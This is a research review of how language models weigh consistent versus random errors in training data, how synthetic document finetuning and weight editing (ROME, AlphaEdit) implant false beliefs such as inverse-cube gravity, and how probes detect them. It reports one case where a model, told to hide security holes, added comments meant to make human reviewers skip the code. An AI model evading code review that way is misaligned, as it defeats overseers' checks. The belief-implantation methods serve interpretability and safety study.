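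The revised paper also tests cases where the model can learn which false rule applies to which problem, for example by whether the first number is even. The share of correct answers fell to about 43 to 45% in these cases, so the models slightly favoured the errors. Multiple false rules therefore do not lead a model to favour correct answers if it can work out when each rule applies.

Scattered errors still do less harm in practice than consistent ones. A user usually sees one answer, and a model set to give its most probable answer will be right even if it only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, provided that no single mistake is as common as the correct answer. Random errors are spread over many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most common one even when most answers are wrong. A consistent error loses this advantage because it produces the same wrong answer each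 time. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-weight models write solutions by choosing the most probable output, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems and those trained with the false rule solved 35.6%.

### The compression idea

A link between prediction and compression motivated the experiments. If a predictor gives an event probability p, the event takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a text well can also store it compactly. The total loss that training minimises is the length of the compressed training text, up to the choice of unit. *Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression* similarly argues that language models learn by keeping only the information in their training data relevant to their objective.

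Krestnikov combined this link with the minimum description length principle, under which the best theory of some data is the one that gives the smallest total of

L(theory) + L(data | theory)

where L is length in bits. The correct rules of algebra are short, and they settle the correct answer to every problem. Random errors have no rule behind them. If each of 5,000 problems has ten equally likely wrong answers, recording which one occurred takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per problem, or about 16,600 bits altogether. A single false rule needs to be stated only once, like the correct one. Two false rules assigned at random need one extra bit per problem to record which applies, or 5,000 bits. On this account, training favours whichever set of answers is cheaper to describe, and truth wins only when the errors are expensive.

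The principle chooses between theories, though, whereas the model has to predict a training text that contains both kinds of solution. Let q be the probability it gives to the correct answer, and suppose it divides the rest evenly among k wrong ones. Half of the solutions are correct, so its average loss is

loss = −½ log q − ½ log[(1 − q)/k]

= −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q) + ½ log k

The last term measures how unpredictable the errors are and doesn't contain q, so the loss is smallest at q = ½ whether there is one possible wrong answer or a thousand. A model that learned the training text perfectly would therefore have no preference for the truth in either condition.

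The 59.0% share must then come from how a limited model learns. One plausible reason is that the model practises the same rules on every correct solution, but learns nothing from a random mistake that helps with the next problem. A model that has not fully learned the text may then know the correct answers better than the wrong ones. A false rule would be at no disadvantage, because the model gets just as much practice with it as with the correct one. This explanation keeps part of the compression idea, but it is based on what is easy to learn and does not assume that the training objective rewards truth.

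Krestnikov's other experiments gave the compression idea mixed support at best. One tested whether adding observations that contradicted a false rule's predictions would make the rule harder to compress. In further versions, the text added a special correction for each failure, applied one systematic correction, or made the rule's predictions too vague to fail. A theory that needs a new correction for each observation takes longer to describe, so the model should have begun to disfavour it. Pairwise accuracy stayed at about 49% in every version. The flaw in that measure doesn't explain the result, because each problem had only one wrong answer.

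The observations alone may have failed to favour correct arithmetic because the errors were so regular. One of the false rules was ab = a(b − 1), under which 6 × 7 is 36. Its answer is always too small by exactly a, so a model can learn to predict the discrepancy along with the mistake. In the experiment, needing special corrections did not put the false rule at a disadvantage either, which is harder to explain. Krestnikov compares these corrections to the epicycles that astronomers added to keep Earth-centred astronomy in line with observation, and to the assumptions that phlogiston chemists made about weight.

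Another experiment used an invented world described in English, with 50 animals, plants, minerals and potions and 15 rules about them, such as that a crystal hotter than 150 degrees glows. Krestnikov gave each rule a set of false outcomes and varied how many of them appeared in training. The compression idea predicts that two competing falsehoods should do worse than one. Instead, pairwise accuracy fell from 46.6% with one false outcome to 39.8% with two, and reached only 60.0% with sixteen. The failure is clear because pairwise accuracy favours the truth when there are two wrong answers. Krestnikov suggests that ordinary language makes it easy to store contradictory claims side by side, since "has thin scales" and "has dense armor plates" are just two phrases to remember.

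The result for false rules with a learnable pattern is also hard to explain by compression. Two false rules, with instructions for when to use each, take slightly longer to describe than one correct rule, so compression gives no reason for a model to favour them. Yet the share of correct answers fell below one half.

There was also an exception in the opposite direction, in which the models disfavoured one error even though it followed a single rule. Consistency therefore does not guarantee that an error will do as well as the truth. This rule may have been hard for these models to learn despite being consistent.

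### How often each answer appears

When a false rule is about as easy to learn as the correct one, the model's preference depends heavily on how often each appears in training. Krestnikov varied the proportion of correct solutions in a simpler setup, where each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model with 3.5 million weights preferred the correct solution.

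| Correct / wrong solutions in training | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 80% | 47% |
| 40 / 60 | 79% | 28% |
| 30 / 70 | 75% | 15% |
| 20 / 80 | 69% | 10% |

When 60% of the training examples followed the false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. These percentages are not the probabilities that the models gave to the false answer. A model that copied the training frequencies perfectly would prefer the majority answer in every pair, even at 40/60. The real models copied them less exactly, but they tended strongly towards the majority answer.

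Copying frequencies can also explain the results with random errors, which seem more hopeful. In that case, the models still preferred the correct answer in 67% of pairs when only one solution in ten was correct. If nine-tenths of the solutions are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly over ten possibilities, each wrong answer appears 9% of the time and the correct one 10%, so a model that copied frequencies would prefer the correct answer in every comparison.

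*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports training models on arithmetic data in which random numbers of the same length replaced some of the correct answers. The models still performed well when up to 80% of the answers were random. Here too, the correct answer was probably the most common answer to each problem, because the random ones were spread over so many numbers. The models did worse when trained on their own earlier output, even when it was about as accurate as the randomised data. A model's own mistakes tend to be systematic, so they can reinforce each other.

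For rejected theories, the balance of the training text may therefore matter more than the theory's merits. When a developer finetunes a model on thousands of documents about phlogiston, nothing in those documents contradicts the false theory. Krestnikov's frequencies don't apply directly here, because those models were trained on both answers mixed together from the start. A finetuned model has already been pretrained on a vast amount of modern chemistry, and it is unclear how many later documents it takes to outweigh that. The result also depends on how plausible the claim is given what the model has already learned, and on any sign that its source is unreliable.

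### Consistent changes to ordinary text

Algebra has unusually sharp rules, so Krestnikov also used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One altered version replaced each name with a random name of the same type, so a paragraph on French history might mention the Japanese city of Kumamoto. The other made the same replacements everywhere, so France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. Krestnikov trained the models on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs and tested them on 2,000 unseen pairs.

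The model with 86 million weights favoured the original paragraph in 71.4% of pairs with random replacements and in 45.9% with consistent ones. The first figure is hard to interpret because each name had many possible random replacements, so the model could have favoured the original only because it was the most common. The second figure is more informative because each name had just one replacement, and it gives no sign that the model favoured the real names over consistent replacements.

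A renamed world, however, is an especially favourable case for falsehood, because renaming changes only the labels and keeps all the relations between the facts. If every mention of Paris becomes Tokyo and every mention of France becomes Japan, Tokyo is still a capital and Japan still has a revolution in 1789. Phlogiston theory differs from modern chemistry in the relations themselves, since it treats burning as the loss of phlogiston rather than the gain of oxygen. Swapping the words "phlogiston" and "oxygen" throughout a chemistry textbook would therefore produce nonsense rather than phlogiston theory.

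Krestnikov also tested the effect in a more natural setting by adding contradictory mathematics, which made up 8% of the text, to educational web pages. An earlier version of the paper presented the result as confirmation, based on a model with about a billion weights and one training run for each kind of error. The revised paper reports two runs with 490 million weights and treats the pairwise figures only as descriptive. There is therefore still little evidence for the effect in a mixed collection of real text.

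### What could count against a rejected theory

Krestnikov's models could not independently check that 3(2x + 5) is not 6x + 5, because they could not count anything or substitute a number for x and see the result. In the main experiment, the training text contained two ways of writing solutions, and no other subject depended on which one was right. Real science has many such dependencies. A chemist's account of burning has to agree with the readings on a balance, and an astronomer's planetary theory is used to predict where Mars will be next month.

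Two of Krestnikov's smaller experiments introduced dependencies of this kind. In the first, each solution ended with a check, such as dividing a product to recover the original number or substituting a solution back into its equation. Correct solutions passed, but under the false rule that makes 6 × 7 equal 36, dividing 36 by 7 gives 5.14… instead of 6. With the checks, the smallest model's pairwise accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 44.3% for the same tasks without them.

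The flaw in pairwise accuracy affects this result too, so it may not show a model rejecting a theory because it failed a test. Correct solutions always end with a discrepancy of zero, while false ones end with many different discrepancies, so each false solution is less probable even if the model gives both rules equal probability. The advantage also shrank as the models grew, to 64.2% at 12 million weights and 60.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov suggests that larger models absorb the false rule more readily. Another possibility is that they are better at predicting the result of the failed check, which would make the false solutions more probable. A share-based measurement could help distinguish these explanations.

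The second experiment added correct problems from neighbouring topics, such as finding the equation of a tangent line, to a collection that taught false rules for derivatives. The added problems all used the true rules. When they made up a quarter of the text, the smallest model's pairwise accuracy on derivatives rose from 35.2% to 56.0%, while its accuracy on other topics hardly changed. When they made up half, accuracy on derivatives was lower, at 45.4%. The neighbouring topics may have exposed the false rules, but the added problems also gave the model more examples of true derivatives, and frequency alone could account for at least part of the rise.

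Neither experiment shows that a model can use evidence to reject a false theory. They do suggest that a fair test would need a collection that presents phlogiston and oxygen equally often and includes weighings of burnt metals in texts that favour neither theory. Otherwise any shift towards oxygen could come from extra exposure to modern chemistry.

In real text, true statements also tend to appear together, a clue to truth that Ravfogel and colleagues studied. Krestnikov's problems lack this clue because each stands alone and no author is reliable across many of them. From ordinary text, a model might learn that writers who are right about the boiling point of water are usually right about combustion. The same clue could mislead it about a historical theory, since Priestley was a careful observer who was wrong about phlogiston but right about much else.

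People who build scientific datasets face a related problem. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on errors in data collected from published papers, notes that when several independent sources report the same quantity, the correct values outnumber a random error. But a systematic error, such as a unit that many papers misread in the same way, can become the majority. No purely statistical method can then distinguish it from the truth, so dataset builders have to apply physics or trace where the values came from. A chemist could do either for phlogiston, by weighing the magnesium or by noting that most books defending the theory date from the eighteenth century. Language models can learn about both from text, but Krestnikov's experiments gave them no dates or sources.

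Historical texts also differ from Krestnikov's single false rule because the supporters of a theory often disagree. The writings of phlogiston chemists, for example, contain several competing explanations for why a metal gains weight when it burns. A model trained on them might assign each one a lower probability than the modern explanation, even if their combined probability were higher. Documents written from a single universe context give the false theory one answer to every question, and in the arithmetic experiments truth had no advantage under that condition.

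Krestnikov suggests testing phlogiston against oxygen, miasma against germs, and Earth-centred against Sun-centred astronomy next. Each test would have to include every answer that the old theory's supporters gave. Comparing the modern answer with one old answer at a time could again suggest a preference for the truth when the old theory's supporters were only divided among several answers.

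## How deep an implanted law of gravity goes

Krestnikov's models saw true and false answers mixed together from the start, whereas a finished language model has already read many texts in which gravity weakens with the square of distance. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead. Slocum and colleagues later used the same law as one of 24 false claims in a more thorough test of belief. In both studies, the models used the false law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to judge it directly.

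The law is a single equation, not a framework, but it is a better stand-in for a framework than most implanted claims because so much of astronomy depends on it.

### What the law would imply

Under Newton's law, the attraction between masses M and m at distance r is F = GMm/r². The implanted version is F = GMm/r³, so doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. A model can get this result just by swapping one exponent for another.

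The consequences for the planets take more work. To begin with, the constant G needs a new value. With the usual number and distances in metres, the Sun's pull on the Earth would be about 150 billion times too weak, and a year would last some 387,000 years. Suppose the author of the documents therefore picks a G that keeps the Earth's year at one year. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period T needs a force of 4π²mr/T² to stay on the circle. Setting this equal to the force of gravity gives

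inverse square: T² = 4π²r³/GM, so T ∝ r^1.5

inverse cube: T² = 4π²r⁴/GM, so T ∝ r²

Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Its year lasts about 1.88 Earth years, which matches the real law (1.524^1.5 ≈ 1.88), whereas the false law would make it about 2.32 Earth years (1.524² ≈ 2.32).

The Moon is a harder problem. It is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, so under the inverse-square law it should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/60², or 1/3,600, of the rate at which an apple falls. Newton used this as a check on the law. Under the inverse-cube law the fraction is 1/216,000, and the Moon would take about 211 days to go round instead of 27. No choice of G can fix this, because the same constant governs the apple and the Moon. (The calculation treats the Earth's mass as if it were all at the centre, which is exact for an inverse-square law but not for an inverse-cube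 one.)

The planets would also lose their stable orbits. Let L be a planet's angular momentum per unit of mass, which for a circular orbit is its speed times its distance. The planet's outward acceleration is then

inverse square: L²/r³ − GM/r²

inverse cube: L²/r³ − GM/r³ = (L² − GM)/r³

If something nudges a planet outwards under the real law, the centrifugal term shrinks faster than the gravitational term, so gravity pulls the planet back. Under the false law both terms shrink at the same rate, so nothing brings it back. If Earth moved 0.1% too fast for a circular orbit, its distance from the Sun would double in about six years, and if it moved 0.1% too slowly, it would fall into the Sun in about three and a half.

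Someone who believed the law and worked out its consequences would have to reject the known length of the Martian year, Newton's comparison with the Moon and the survival of the solar system, or find a further mechanism that accounts for them. A universe context therefore has to specify more than the law itself. If it leaves out the planets, the model can answer questions about them only from its old knowledge. The model will probably answer that a year on Mars lasts 687 days, which doesn't show whether it rejects the new law or has never connected the law to the Martian year.

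### From a universe context to a trained model

Wang and colleagues first had a language model condense the universe context into a set of key facts. The model then proposed, wrote and revised documents for each fact separately, so the number of documents grows quickly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a pipeline with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type. That makes 33,000 ideas, with up to ten documents written for each.

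The documents also need to treat the claim in different ways. In a recent version of the pipeline, Sutradhar and Roger vary the documents' length and their register, from encyclopedic to casual. Some documents state the claim, some explain it in detail, and others mention it in passing or assume it. A final edit removes hedges and any allusion to the truth. A corpus on inverse-cube gravity made this way might include a textbook chapter that derives the law and a satellite operator's checklist that merely relies on it.

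Consistency between the documents and the universe context mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues first reported that rewriting the documents greatly strengthened belief. Two months later, they found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts. Some drafts therefore contradicted it, and rewriting had been fixing those contradictions. Once the bug was fixed, rewriting helped only modestly.

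Slocum and colleagues then took a set of poor documents and improved one quality at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed better with the universe context and when they supported the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect. Citing famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. There was little sign that the models had learned to discount unreliable sources, though in principle they could.

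More varied documents made the models much better at using the claim in related tasks but made little difference to how well they answered direct questions. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had produced them, down to a single prompt that yielded only paraphrases of the universe context. Training on thousands of restatements of phlogiston theory might therefore produce a model that can recite the theory but seldom reasons with it.

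Surprisingly little text could compete with pretraining. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the study, was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, though only a small part of them concerned any one of the claims. The least plausible claims needed more documents, and belief in them kept rising up to 40,000. The documents also had to be more varied. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in one such claim fell from 80% to 50% on open questions.

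The main experiments used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, which cost roughly $80 to generate. The team tagged these documents and mixed them with an equal number of web pages before finetuning with LoRA. The documents contained no conversations with a user, so a model that relied on the cube law in a chat was applying it in a different kind of text.

### Using the law and judging it

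Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the inverse-cube documents and tested it in several ways. It used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but chose the inverse-square law when they showed it a description of each and asked which was more likely to be true.

They found this pattern elsewhere too. The side-by-side comparison was their hardest test, and models did worse on it the less plausible the claim was. One false claim was that human reviewers skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When instructed to hide security holes in its code, a model trained on this claim sometimes added such comments, but it almost always recognised the claim as false in the side-by-side comparison.

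The models thus seem to have kept both accounts and used whichever the task called for, which is a form of compartmentalization by task. In the astronomy experiment, all the prompts were in an old style, so it remained unclear whether the old theory would appear outside that style. Here the questions were in plain modern English, and the false law still appeared until something led the model to evaluate whether it was true.

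The comparison may change what the model believes instead of revealing what it believed beforehand, because it shows the model a full description of the truth. When Wang and colleagues put the true description in the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, scores for the false claims fell on the other tests as well.

### Twenty-four claims and three methods

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by how plausible a model would find them.

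| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

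They implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and they kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit.

AlphaEdit treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table. The model's activations for a subject are a key k, and Wk is the value stored under it. To replace one fact with another, the method calculates a change Δ to the matrix such that

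(W + Δ)k = v, and ΔK₀ = 0

where v is the value that leads to the new answer. K₀ is a large collection of keys for other facts, which the researchers gathered from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia. The second condition means that the edit leaves those facts alone.

This kind of edit works well for swapping Paris for Rome as the capital of France. But a universe context contains claims such as that a vote passed by a surprisingly narrow margin. If the editor states such a claim briefly, the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. If the editor adds context, the key picks up information about the whole sentence and the edit becomes noisy. Making many more edits per claim did not consistently help.

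### Related tasks

The tests of generality included practical tasks, questions about consequences, and rough numerical estimates several steps removed from the claim. Another language model judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the truth. Answers that fitted neither did not count.

SDF and prompting both did well, though less so on practical tasks involving egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. In one task, the researchers implanted the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, then asked for help with a trading algorithm. The SDF model built the idea into its code and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave conventional advice on the same subject.

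The inverse-cube law also affected answers well outside the usual physics problems, including estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The law is relevant to that question, so this counts as generalization. However, the judge only decided which law an answer fitted better. A lower estimate could come from a vague idea that weaker gravity makes planets rarer, while an accurate one would have to account for the loss of stable orbits. Asking for the length of the Martian year would be a stricter test because it has one right answer under each law.

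The SDF models gave similar answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. They had therefore learned more than a set of English phrases.

### Challenges and longer reasoning

When the researchers warned the models that their training had included something false, the prompted models often dropped the claim, while the SDF models' belief in it fell only slightly. In four-turn debates with another language model, the SDF models often defended their position with details from the universe context.

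Egregiously false claims held up less well. As in the earlier study, the model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the law in physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find what was false in a text that stated the law, it named the law.

This request implies that the text contains an error, so a cooperative model might name the most obvious candidate even if it had believed it. But when the model trained on the Kansas claim received the same request, it raised a muddled objection to a minor detail, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The wording alone did not make that model give up its claim, which makes it more likely that the gravity model still had access to the real law.

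The researchers also tested whether the SDF models were only playing along. They told a model without SDF training to pretend that a claim was true, and it passed the ordinary tests. They then set up situations in which the false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave up subtle claims and false past events far more often than the SDF models did. This difference did not appear for egregious claims such as the false law of gravity, so the gravity model may have been playing along.

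Good evidence in the prompt changed what almost any model believed. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the SDF models' belief in the false one dropped substantially. But a model without SDF training largely accepted the false account when the search returned that instead. The drop in the SDF models may therefore reflect how readily models defer to search results more than how weakly they held the claim.

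Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would help a model notice that its beliefs conflict, and found that it did not consistently reduce belief in the implanted claims. They used Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, or forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. In about 90% of cases or more, the model ended its reasoning with the same position it started with. For example, it acknowledged that 350°F is common baking advice but still settled on the false temperature of 450°F.

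This is weaker evidence about gravity than it looks, because the test covered six claims and inverse-cube gravity was not one of them. The two egregious claims, on baking and on code comments, have few consequences that a model could check by calculation, whereas calculating the Moon's orbit is enough to show that the inverse-cube law is false. The longest reasoning was also only about 1,200 tokens, because Qwen began to repeat itself beyond that. Models that can reason productively for much longer might find contradictions that Qwen missed.

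### Why some claims were harder to implant

Slocum and colleagues measured how plausible the unmodified model found each claim. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, this probability predicted about 60% of the variation between claims in how well SDF worked (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well.

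However, a claim may have a low starting probability because it contradicts many texts or because it contradicts many other facts the model has learned. The cake temperature contradicts thousands of recipes, but little else depends on it. The cube law contradicts many textbooks and also conflicts with the calendar, the tides and spaceflight. The egregious class includes both kinds of claim, so the results do not show which kind of conflict made those claims fragile.

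The difference matters for rejected theories. Phlogiston theory contradicts modern chemistry books about as directly as the cube law contradicts physics books, but chemists spent decades making it fit the observations they had. If conflict with other knowledge is the main obstacle, a well-developed theory should be easier to implant than a bare false law. If the main obstacle is instead the amount of contrary text, coherence will not help much. One way to find out would be to implant two versions of inverse-cube gravity, one that states only the law and one that also accounts for the planets and the Moon.

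### What the probes detected

For the first set of probes, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from one of Llama's middle layers, using 200 true and false statements about ordinary things, such as whether a named company was an airline. They then applied the probe to the implanted subjects. For gravity, they presented a multiple-choice question with the true and false laws as options and recorded the activations after each answer. An implanted claim counted as believed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

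By this standard, both SDF and prompting worked for most claims but not for the most egregious ones. Prompted models did well on the probes even though they readily gave up the claims under pressure, so a high score on this kind of probe isn't enough to show that a model believes a claim.

The researchers therefore built a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of synthetic documents for both. They added 20 subjects on which the model had no new training. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe to separate true from false statements on the other 59, then tested it on the one left out. According to Slocum and colleagues, if the probe still labels a held-out implanted falsehood as false, this suggests that the model has kept some knowledge of the truth.

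The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all of the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before.

A probe that detects a false claim responds to a difference in how the model represents it, but disbelief is only one possible cause of that difference. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, presumably because their author knew that the claims were unusual. When the researchers broke the probe down into more interpretable parts, some responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual. The probe could therefore be detecting the documents' tone of surprise rather than the model's disbelief.

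The 20 implanted truths were included to reduce this problem, because a probe that merely recognised synthetic documents would have misclassified them too. When the researchers left them out of the probe's training, it detected more of the false events from before the cutoff, which shows that training a model on synthetic documents leaves traces unrelated to truth. The control is imperfect because a document about a real event is less likely to call it astonishing than one about bees that break the sound barrier. The model's training for this experiment also included no ordinary web pages, which may have made the traces stronger.

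A probe's failure to detect a falsehood is just as hard to interpret. The model has no contrary knowledge about events after its training data ends, so there may be no disbelief for the probe to detect. A linear probe can also miss information that a more complicated one would find, and 60 subjects are few for learning a general difference between truth and falsehood.

Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations partway through its calculations into the words they make more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. In an SDF model based on Qwen3-8B, these words came up for false claims in general, but for the claim the model had been trained on, they came up no more often than when an unmodified model recalled something true. This is good evidence that the training had removed an obvious internal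 sign of disbelief, although a model could register a falsehood in some way that doesn't involve those words.

For inverse-cube gravity, the internal and behavioural tests mostly agree. Even the ordinary probes classified the most egregious claims as false, and the gravity model could identify the law as an error when asked. The model had learned to calculate with the new law while retaining the old one.

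### Larger models and whole theories

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Belief in the claims stayed level or rose with size, although bigger models know more about the world and so might be expected to resist. Wang and colleagues likewise found no decline in belief across three Claude models of increasing capability. All of these models are now far behind the best available.

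Others have since used the method, though mostly for other purposes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* independently repeats part of Wang and colleagues' work, using one new claim, 10,000 documents and Llama 3.3 70B. The model generally kept the belief through three stress tests. Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, report on newer models in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), including gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights. They offer practical advice and did not set out to replicate the tests of belief depth.

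Højmark and Scheurer's main difficulty was the opposite of the one with gravity. Their models could state the implanted information when asked, but often failed to act on it in a task. The researchers got better results by leaving out the tag and sometimes the web pages, and by writing documents closer to the situations they would test. For example, a general document about regulators' taste in programming might not change how a model rewrites a particular kind of code, whereas a document about that kind of rewriting would. This approach is sensible if the goal is to change behaviour, but it is less useful for testing whether a model has absorbed a theory, because the closer the documents are to the test, the less the model has to work out for itself.

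The training also had a side effect: gpt-oss-120b trailed off into random text in 2% to 10% of its answers. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single claim made a small model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Some of what looks like belief in an implanted claim could therefore come from a general decline in this ability. Testing the model on false claims it was never taught would help separate the two.

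Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that many uses in AI safety would need larger, connected systems of belief, or values, instead of isolated facts. Inverse-cube gravity could serve as a first step. The universe context would have to explain why the planets keep their orbits, give a new account of the Moon, and state that a planet's year grows with the square of its distance from the Sun. The documents could then apply this rule to Mars and leave out Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A model that had learned the theory would give Jupiter's year as about 27 Earth years, while one that had learned only to repeat the law would probably still give the real figure of 12.

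## Which other beliefs move when one fact is changed

Working out Jupiter's year from a new law takes several steps. Most research on how a change spreads through a model's beliefs has used smaller changes with simpler consequences. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) gives the example of Rome being in France. The Colosseum would then be in France too, and Romans would probably speak French, but the population of Poland should stay the same.

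Changes like this are very different from changing a scientific framework, because a city's location explains very little. They are still useful because a researcher can list many of the beliefs that should change and many that should not.

### How an edit changes the weights

The best-known form of mechanistic editing is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they left the sentence unchanged and saved all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", so the model usually lost the answer "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation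 to see how much of the answer's probability returned.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately.

ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a lookup table, as AlphaEdit later did. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor needs a key and a new value. The key k\* is the average activation at the end of the name "Space Needle", taken over a set of short random texts that end with it. The value v\* comes from a search for an output that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle stays a tower. The new matrix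 is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

and C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, a number that measures how much k overlaps with k\*. How far the edit affects another subject at this layer therefore depends on how similar the two keys are. Logic plays no part in the calculation.

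After ROME edited false facts into GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrased questions. Its accuracy on questions about similar subjects fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit had affected more than one sentence, but the new biography was made up. ROME also works in only one direction. Editing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer about Seattle's landmark, which requires a second edit.

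Each edit disturbs other facts a little, and the damage builds up over many edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) describes a method meant to prevent this. The method collects keys from about 100,000 facts into a matrix K₀ and finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component (the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues close to zero). It then multiplies a proposed change Δ by P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are these directions. This keeps only the part of Δ along these directions, so the model's outputs for those keys stay almost unchanged.

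After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit's success rate on the edited facts was 98.9%, compared with 64.4% for ROME. On similar subjects, accuracy was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 49.4% with ROME, both below the unedited model's 89.5%.

This protection also covers facts that ought to change. If the Colosseum's location is among the 100,000 facts, the calculation is designed to keep it in Italy even after an edit moves Rome to France. That may be one reason AlphaEdit did so badly on related tasks in Slocum and colleagues' comparison.

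### Ripple effects

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of 4,000 edits to test these consequences. The edits are based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half are recent additions to the database. The other half are false, with 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions of six kinds. One false edit gives the musician Prince a brother named Nicholas Carminowe.

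| What the question tests | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| A step beyond the new fact | What do Prince's siblings do? | Carminowe's profession is now included |
| A step towards the new fact | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now included |
| Another name for the subject | Who is Prince Rogers Nelson's sibling? | Carminowe |
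| Other answers that remain true | Which other sibling does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The researchers tested ROME and two other editing methods on four models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit, but average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. The models nearly always answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, perhaps because two names for one person produce similar keys. They did much worse on the other tests. With ROME, GPT-2 XL got 26.5% of the logical consequences right and about 38% of each kind of two-step question.

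It also gave the right answer to only 37.6% of questions about other facts that should have stayed the same. The edit had therefore altered some of these facts as well as failing to change others that it should have. When the researchers examined 200 failures of ROME on each of three models, the old answer had survived in only about a fifth to a quarter of them. In the rest, the model gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or said the answer was unknown.

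Popular subjects were harder. On the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of logical consequences right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The researchers suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. The same could apply to a rejected theory, whose central ideas affect the answers to many questions.

The models could often work out the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, putting "Imagine that" and the false fact in the prompt beat ROME, a weight-editing method, by 29 points on average. Much of the difficulty was therefore in getting a model to use a fact that an edit had put in its weights.

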